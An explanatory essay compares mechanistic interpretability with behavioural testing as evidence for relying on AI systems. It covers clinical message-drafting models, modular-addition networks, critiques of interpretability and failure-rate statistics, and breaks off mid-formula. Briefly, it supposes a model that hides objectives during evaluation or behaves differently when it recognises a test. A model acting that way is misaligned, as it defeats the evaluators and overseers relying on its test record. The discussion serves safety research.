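# Mechanistic interpretability and behavioural testing as grounds for trusting AI systems

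## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system

People deciding whether to rely on an AI system can use two kinds of evidence. Behavioural testing means evaluating the system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Testing takes fairly little effort and is already widely used. Interpretability takes more effort, and researchers still disagree about how much it can show.

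Suppose a hospital has to decide whether a language model, a program that produces text, should draft replies to patients' messages. The drafts could save clinicians time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians deal with up to 20 messages and spend 50 minutes in the inbox each day, 37% of it outside working hours.

A tester would collect patient messages, run the model on them and judge the draft replies. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) did this with 51 messages in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*. Six clinicians scored the drafts out of five without knowing which system had produced each one. Two systems run by the institution, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, while drafts from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, averaged 2.95. But nobody timed the editing or followed the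 patients, so the scores do not establish whether the drafts are clinically safe.

The result of a behavioural test depends on what it measures. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a comparison of AI drafts with physicians' real replies, drawing on 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients, and concludes that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* lists faults from that study, including missing follow-up questions and inaccurate medical details. Tests can also include the physician who reviews the drafts. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates,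 a reference service for clinicians, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edit. That rate depends on both the model and its reviewer, so it could not be found by examining the network's internals.

Inspecting a model's internals gives a different kind of evidence. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined the internals of two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family as they processed hospital discharge summaries. They found an internal pattern that responded to mentions of Black identity and also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening patterns for white patients lowered the share by 1 point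 in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written reasoning never gave race as a factor.

Behavioural testing can also detect racial differences. A tester can swap the stated race in a note and compare the answers, and earlier researchers had found differences this way. But the tester must first suspect race. Only 4.3% of the notes in this study mention it, so swapping the stated word could miss whatever a model infers from the rest of the note. The inspectors, for their part, produced their effect by intervening artificially inside the models, and its size does not show how much race affects the models' answers on ordinary notes.

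### Why nobody can look up the rules

The hospital cannot simply read the program, because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. The network turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple curve or cut-off, and passes them on. The values of the network's internal units as it processes an input are called activations. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random.

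Training sets the network's weights. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program measures the error and calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change it. These rates of change are called gradients. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process across an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other models rate more highly.

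Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error. They do not write rules such as "if the message mentions chest pain, advise emergency care", and if the trained network contains anything like this rule, it may be scattered over many weights.

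No one can test an AI system on every possible input. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that behavioural testing should therefore be combined with mechanistic interpretability. Their example is CLIP, an image model that researchers examined in 2021. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Inside the model, the researchers found units that responded to both images and written text, which explained the mistake and allowed them to predict others like it. Kästner and Crook hold that researchers would not have foreseen the mistake through ordinary reliability testing. This is a fair point about ordinary tests, though a single photograph of a labelled apple exposes the fault without any inspection of the model, and the difficulty is in thinking to try one.

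### Testing, and what an evaluator can reach

Behavioural testing takes several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that produce harmful or forbidden outputs. In a field trial, real users work with the system and the evaluator records what happens. Field evidence can reveal things that a benchmark of answer quality would miss. For example, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found in a New York health system's logs that 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts offered to them in 2023 and 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages received no response from anyone.

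What evaluators can do beyond this depends on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scale of access from software security and adds a category for documents.

| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Benchmarks; red-teaming by hand or by automated trial and error |
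| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to alter them | Mechanistic interpretability; attacks guided by gradients; fine-tuning (a further round of training) to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and method; better-aimed tests |

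The level of access and the kind of evidence are separate. Someone with white-box access can still run behavioural tests, including stronger ones such as fine-tuning a model and then checking whether it will do something it used to refuse. Inspection also does not require handing over the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the evaluator can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the model.

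The meaning of "grey-box access" varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model, with no view of the internals. A hospital that buys a drafting tool would often have this kind of access.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that outside evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. Their three levels are AL1 (black-box queries with minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access with substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). Most outside evaluators work near the lowest level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and Charnock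 and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The tools of inspection

Even with white-box access, researchers often cannot interpret a network by checking what each internal unit responds to, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as penicillin or a polite refusal. A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The slight interference between these does little harm as long as few are active at once. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since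 units can also come to respond to unrelated things in a network with more units than features.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the model's activations. To build one, an inspector runs the model on notes from patients whose race is on record, saves the activations and fits a formula that predicts race from them. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about race, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

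Researchers try to undo superposition with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. People or other models then name each feature from the text that activates it most, but the names can mislead. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes.

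**Activation patching** tests whether a part of a model contributes causally to its output. The inspector runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a message that mentions a penicillin allergy and the same message without it. The inspector then copies the activations of one internal part from the first run into the second and measures how much the output changes. If the second reply now warns against penicillin, the copied part helps carry information about the allergy from the message to the reply.

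**Circuit tracing** maps a circuit, which is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a more readable substitute replaces some of the network's layers. The inspector gets a graph of the features active on one input, showing how strongly each influences the next and, at the end, the model's output. Because the substitute only approximates the layers it replaces, the graph may capture only part of what happened. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variation.

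**Steering** adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs, so that the activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α is its strength. Ahsan and Wallace used steering to make the models treat a patient as Black. They also tried deleting the feature to reduce bias. When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the smaller model had made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and deleting the feature reduced it to 46%. Deletion worked less well on realistic clinical tasks, so finding a cause inside a network does not yet mean that researchers can fix it.

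### What reliance requires

Relying on a system is different from trusting a person. Patients who trust a physician expect her to be competent, keep her word, care about their interests and answer for her mistakes. People who rely on a system expect only that it will perform as required over a stated range of use, and this is reasonable when there is good evidence that it will. The probability that it does so is its reliability. A warm tone in a system's draft reply may lead people to trust it, but it isn't evidence of reliability.

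What counts as good evidence depends on the claim. A few clear successes establish a claim about capability, such as "The model can summarise a patient's medication history." Failures are weaker evidence against it, because a better prompt might have succeeded. A claim about how rarely the model fails in a stated use, such as "The model omits an urgent warning in fewer than one in a thousand messages from adult primary care patients", requires a great many trials on messages like the ones the hospital receives. The measured failure rate is weaker evidence if the messages later change, which researchers call distribution shift.

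An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks some property. The most contested example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals that shape its behaviour but that it does not reveal when asked or tested. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural evidence can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias, but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals the objective during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it. Inspection has trouble with absence too, since an incomplete map of a network cannot rule out the property in the unmapped parts.

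Rewording a claim can move it from one class to another. A tester can check the claim "Changing the stated race alters fewer than one in a hundred risk ratings on notes like ours" by running enough notes through the system. "Race plays no part in the ratings" is an absence claim, which is much harder to establish. A hospital may need only the first claim.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on each kind of evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the actual system without requiring an account of its inner workings. Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries alone, because there are too many possible inputs for outputs to yield a general understanding. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the most serious safety claims need evidence from inside the system,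 but concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it on its own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagree about how much assurance inspecting a system's internals could give, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety doubts that systems this complex have explanations simple enough for people to use. Barez and colleagues, who favour using both kinds of evidence, say that much of the field rests on a largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

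## Can a network's structure explain its properties?

Chemists and materials scientists explain how a substance behaves by the arrangement of its parts. For example, when red-hot steel cools slowly, iron and carbon have time to separate into alternating soft and hard layers, and the steel stays fairly easy to bend. If a metalworker plunges the same steel into water instead, the carbon atoms stay trapped among the iron atoms and distort the crystal, which makes the steel hard and brittle. The ingredients are the same, but the different cooling changes the structure, which changes the properties.

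Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Research Paradigm of Materials Science Tetrahedra with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this scheme developed. Until the 1960s, metallurgists and ceramicists worked largely apart and concentrated on the link between structure and properties. By the early 1970s the merged field had added processing and performance (how well a material serves in use), and researchers drew the four as the corners of a tetrahedron. After the Materials Genome Initiative of 2011 put much of this knowledge into digital form, researchers moved towards inverse design, starting from the properties they want and working back to a material that nobody has made yet.

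A similar scheme for neural networks might look like this:

| Place in the scheme | Steel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Recipe, heating and cooling | Training data and training procedure |
| Structure | Arrangement of iron and carbon atoms | Weights, features and circuits |
| Properties | Hardness, toughness | Accuracy, refusal of harmful requests, honesty |
| Performance | How a blade or a bridge holds up | How the system behaves in, say, a hospital |

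Zhang and colleagues propose a version for AI research in which the network's architecture takes the place of structure. But developers choose the architecture before training, and two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently. Kästner and Crook argue that the structure worth studying emerges during training.

For the comparison to hold, researchers would need laws that connect the rows of the table. Each law would relate something measurable inside a network to one of the network's properties, hold across many networks, and let researchers predict that property in a new network before testing it. Explaining a property of one network after observing it is a start, but it doesn't establish such a law.

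### A network that learned to add

One of the most thoroughly explained networks only does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, without being given the rule.

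The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump **grokking**.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and activations and concluded that the network turns addition into rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it converts a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113, and does the same for b.
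2. It adds the two angles by means of the school identities cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb). Whole turns make no difference to an angle, so 126 and 13 land on the same point.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

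A single frequency would separate the candidate answers poorly. For 55 + 71, frequency 14 gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1, but gives 21 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35, however, gives 21 a score of −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4.

The researchers first checked that these formulas matched the network. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

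They then tested the explanation with ablations, deleting or replacing parts of the network to see what changed. When they replaced the 433 units with their formulas, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the activations that the algorithm needs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

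Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow its development. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation algorithm, but its results on new pairs hardly improved. Then weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights throughout training, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

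At pass 9,000, therefore, the network would have failed a test on new sums, even though an inspector would have found most of a working adder inside it. But the inspector would have had to know what to look for, and Nanda and colleagues derived both measures from the finished network. They also say that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

In this case the mechanism adds nothing to what testing can establish about accuracy, because anyone can test all 12,769 pairs. The work does show that people can explain a trained network almost completely, though this took a great deal of manual effort and they already knew the task's rule.

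### The same answers by other algorithms

Networks with the same ability can differ in structure, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained slightly different networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they learned different algorithms. Some used the rotation algorithm, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used one they call the Pizza.

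The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The Clock has to multiply the inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a network's ordinary layers compute easily.

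The Pizza works poorly when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Its scores are the Clock's multiplied by |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. With only one circle left, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. Intact networks avoid these failures by using several circles at once.

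Intact networks of both kinds answered every sum correctly. A tester who saw only the answers could not have told the two kinds apart, though one with grey-box access to the output scores could have.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, with a sharp boundary between them that shifted as the networks became wider. A chart of these results resembles those metallurgists use to look up which structure an alloy will have at a given temperature. But most of the networks did not fit the chart. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines, looping curves and other arrangements that Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

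### What later work on addition has added

Some researchers have since looked for a single description that covers the different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesises that the networks all compute the same map from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, to a circle, and differ only in the intermediate steps. A point on the torus represents two input numbers, one on each of two circles, and a point on the single circle represents their sum.

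The agreement is partly guaranteed, since any network that adds correctly must map each pair of numbers to its sum. The hypothesis goes beyond this only where it predicts similarities in how the networks compute the sum, such as the circles. The many networks without circles in Zhong and colleagues' experiments would be a good test of it.

Other work asks why training produces these structures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises earlier theory for assuming that waves were the right way to describe the weights. It tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, by working out which of those statistics dominate the gradients. For this one task, researchers are close to explaining how processing (here, training) leads to structure.

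*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that got only 0.40% of sums right because their training data contained so many wrong answers. Their weights still held most of the wave pattern that addition requires. When the researchers extracted this pattern and built idealised networks from it, those networks got 95.8% right. Inspection had therefore found a nearly complete method in networks that failed almost every test. But only the rebuilt networks were accurate, and anyone who relied on the originals would still have got wrong answers.

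### The case for a science of structure

Addition is an artificial task, and supporters of a broader science point to more natural ones. Kästner and Crook's main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues found units that seemed to detect curves. They traced the connections back to the input and found that early layers detect simple edges, which later layers combine into lines and then into curves. This circuit has about 50,000 weights. To rule out that the units merely recognised certain curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves in different colours and fills, and the units still responded.

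One of the researchers then followed the explanation to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Chemists similarly confirm a proposed molecular structure by synthesising the molecule and comparing it with the natural substance. Kästner and Crook conclude that knowing a network's functional organisation (its working parts and how they interact) lets people anticipate its behaviour in situations they have not tested. The example supports this conclusion for curve detection, one small part of what InceptionV1 does.

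Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, want a science of how training data shapes a network's structure and how that structure shapes generalisation, which is how the network behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. They begin with underspecification, which means that many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Developers try to make models safe mainly by choosing what to train them on, so they need to know which of these settings the data will produce.

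Parts of the path are already known. Networks tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Small language models, for example, learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later structures such as nested brackets. There is also a candidate law, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It gives each possible solution an approximate cost:

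cost ≈ n·ℓ + λ·log n

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average error on them and λ measures its complexity. Learning favours the solution with the lowest value of the formula. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters most when there are many examples, but with fewer examples a simpler solution can have the lower value even if it is less accurate. For example, if a crude solution's average error is 0.01 higher than the intended solution's but its complexity is 5 lower, the crude solution has the lower value until there are about 4,200 examples.

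A simple solution might satisfy most of the training data without being what the developers wanted. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning, an idealisation that ordinary training need not follow, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which the theory has been a useful guide. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the mathematical connection between the algorithms found inside networks and generalisation.

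Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more confident. They point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network and write down exactly how training changes them. Few other scientists can observe their subject so fully. They think networks are hard to explain because millions of simple changes interact. They still expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, and cite as evidence simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, calculations for infinitely wide networks, and regularities that recur across very different systems. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

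This theory would mostly describe averages, since Simon and colleagues say the work they review aims for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees. An engineer could use it to forecast a hospital model's overall error and still not know how often the model will leave out an urgent warning. The theory is also unfinished. Simon and colleagues call present understanding primitive and say developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

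### Laws that leave out the mechanism

The best-known quantitative laws in the field make no reference to a network's internal structure. A **scaling law** predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. Developers estimate the other quantities by training a series of smaller models. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many weights will halve the second term. They can then forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

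Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to the laws of Kepler and Boyle. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them, so a law can be accurate and useful before anyone knows the mechanism. In terms of the steel table, a scaling law relates processing directly to a property, without describing structure. Developers obtain scaling laws by measuring the outputs of many models, which is a form of behavioural testing.

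But loss is only one property, and rarely the one that matters to a user. A hospital, for example, cannot learn from a forecast of the loss whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI developers to chemical engineers who control their ingredients and conditions to get a predictable yield, but say that AI developers do not know in advance exactly what their product will be able to do. Nanda and colleagues note that loss can fall smoothly as models get larger while scores on particular tasks jump abruptly, although Zhong and colleagues add that claims about such jumps depend on how one measures performance.

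### Complexity and compression

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) presents Dan Hendrycks's argument that the search for mechanisms is a mistake. He describes a large AI model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole does not follow simply from the parts. Scientists study other complex systems at a higher level. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron.

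The essay also makes an argument from compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out. It will tend to omit the unusual cases in which no simple rule works, which are often the cases in which a system does harm.

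The essay also points to interpretability's poor record. A 2020 study examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, and found that some barely changed when researchers randomised the weights in layers of the network. In 2021 researchers thought they had found what a unit in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders are a more recent example.

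In reply to the point about complexity, Kästner and Crook argue that nobody needs to explain every weight. Patterns recur throughout a network, and an abstract description is often enough. Metallurgists likewise explain the hardness of steel without describing every atom. An explanation of one property can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole system.

The addition network also weakens the argument from compression. It has more than 200,000 weights, but a few lines of trigonometry describe what it does on every input. A far smaller program could do the same job, but training produced the large network. A network can therefore be large even when its behaviour has a short explanation. This reply works for tasks that have a short rule, such as addition. But nobody knows a short rule for recognising a pedestrian, an example the essay takes from Geoffrey Hinton, and there may be none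 for replying well to a patient.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Circuits in language models typically explain only part of a behaviour, and the rare failures may lie in the rest. In the addition network, the researchers could check that removing the unexplained part did no damage by trying every input, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that.

Hendrycks still supports some inspection of a network's internals. He favours representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens those patterns to change behaviour. He says this has already made models more honest and more resistant to attack. He therefore disagrees with supporters of mechanistic interpretability much more about the level at which to study a network than about whether its internals are worth studying.

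### The microprocessor test

Even if a network has an explanation that people could understand, researchers' methods might fail to find it. Jonas and Kording (2017) raised this doubt about neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Neuroscientists cannot independently check whether their methods explain the brain correctly, so Jonas and Kording tried popular methods on a classic computer chip, which engineers already understand at every level. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

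*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment from 2014, describes a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card. She has learned that the card is necessary for the picture, but not how it produces one. In many experiments on neural networks, researchers likewise delete a part, see an ability disappear and conclude that the part is responsible for it.

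Kästner and Crook think that AI researchers are better placed than neuroscientists, because they know every weight in a network and can carry out any experiment on it. That is true, but it does not resolve the problem Jonas and Kording found. They could also carry out any experiment on their chip, and the methods still did not work.

A better answer is to require an explanation good enough to replace or rebuild the part it describes. Besides deleting parts, Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the network's middle layer with formulas and showed that the network still added correctly. Olah and colleagues built a working curve detector from their description. The neuropsychologist could not have built a video card from her map of the damage. Explanations that pass this test show more than which parts are necessary, but so far they cover small networks or small parts of larger ones.

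### Several explanations for one network

Zhong and colleagues showed that different networks can use different algorithms for the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more awkward problem, which is that a single network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network it runs. They found that:

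- several different circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour without error;
- a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation;
- several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects perfectly;
- a single algorithm could match equally well in several different places.

Statisticians would say the explanation is not identifiable, meaning the data and the method's assumptions do not single out one answer. If two explanations fit perfectly but only one describes a harmless procedure, an inspector has no good reason to report just the harmless one.

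One possible reply is to accept the variety and look for what the explanations have in common, as the papers on a universal algorithm for addition try to do. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation, which would eliminate some candidates. The choice between explanations also may not matter. If two explanations give the same predictions for every input the system will receive, a user can rely on either. If their predictions differ on some input, researchers can try that input and discard the explanation that fails. This is a behavioural test on an input that nobody might have thought to try without the explanations.

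### What structure predicts so far

Researchers have used the structure of small networks to make predictions that came true. The Pizza formula predicted which sums a network would get wrong after most of its circles were removed. Among networks that use circles, attention strength and network width predict fairly well whether a network will learn the Clock or the Pizza. Barez and colleagues report that one account of grokking, which describes it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, predicted new phenomena that experiments then confirmed.

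In larger networks, successes have been limited to single behaviours. The researchers who examined CLIP, for example, could predict other mistakes like the one with the labelled apple. A 2023 Google DeepMind study shows how hard it is to go further. According to the AI Frontiers essay, researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of units that seemed to be involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance, so other parts must have been involved.

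Refusal and honesty are harder to explain from a network's structure. Steering can change both behaviours, but none of the laws described here can be used to predict, from measurements inside a new model, how often it will refuse a harmful request or answer honestly. For now, a hospital that needs either rate has to measure it by testing the model.

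## What testing can establish without knowing the mechanism

A hospital that wants to know how often a drafting model leaves out an urgent warning can run the model on a sample of messages and count the omissions, without knowing how the model works. How much the hospital can conclude from the count depends on the number of messages, where they came from and who checks the drafts.

### What a clean run proves

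Suppose the hospital tests n messages and finds no omissions. If the model fails on each message with probability p, and the results are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

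p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Testers who follow this rule will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

After 3,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to the limit of 0.1%. At a hospital that receives 300 messages a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean one bad draft about every three days. A chatbot with the same test record and 100 million uses a day could fail 100,000 times a day.

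| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Checking time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work |

A single failure among the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the hospital would need about 4,740 tests with only that one failure to get back to 0.1%. It can't discard the result and repeat the tests until a run finishes without a failure, because a model that fails on one message in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 separate runs.

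### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, the results are independent, the system stays the same, and the checker recognises every failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and rarely at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

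A model's failure rate in use can easily exceed the limit inferred from a clean test run if the inputs differ from those tested. Suppose a drafting model fails on 0.02% of messages in English and 1% of messages in Spanish. If only 1% of the test messages are in Spanish, the failure rate in the test is about 0.03%, and a run of 3,000 tests has about a two-in-five chance of showing no failures. At a clinic where 20% of messages are in Spanish, the model's overall failure rate will be about 0.22%, more than twice the limit inferred from the clean run.

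Red-teamers deliberately use a model differently from ordinary users, so their success rate does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The sample would also be unrepresentative if the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them, however carefully the testers chose the messages.

Tests aren't independent when testers expand a small set of messages by rewording each one. Suppose they write ten versions of each of 300 messages, and the model either handles all ten versions of a message or fails on all ten. The hospital then has 300 independent tests rather than 3,000, and the limit is 1%.

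Even a change meant to improve a system can undermine earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed, and they see a long run without trouble from the repair as the only way to regain confidence in the program. Testing likewise has to start again, at least in part, after an update to a language model, and perhaps also after a change in the hospital's standing instructions to it.

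Checkers make mistakes too. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians sent roughly 40% of the faulty drafts without editing them. If a checker misses 40% of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises only modestly, from 0.1% to about 0.17%. But if the checker cannot recognise one kind of failure at all, such as an outdated dose, no number of tests will put a limit on how often it happens.

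### The limits for very high reliability

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a thousand uses. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to verify such a figure by testing. They treated the software as a black box that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability p. Its chance of failing within t hours is then

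1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

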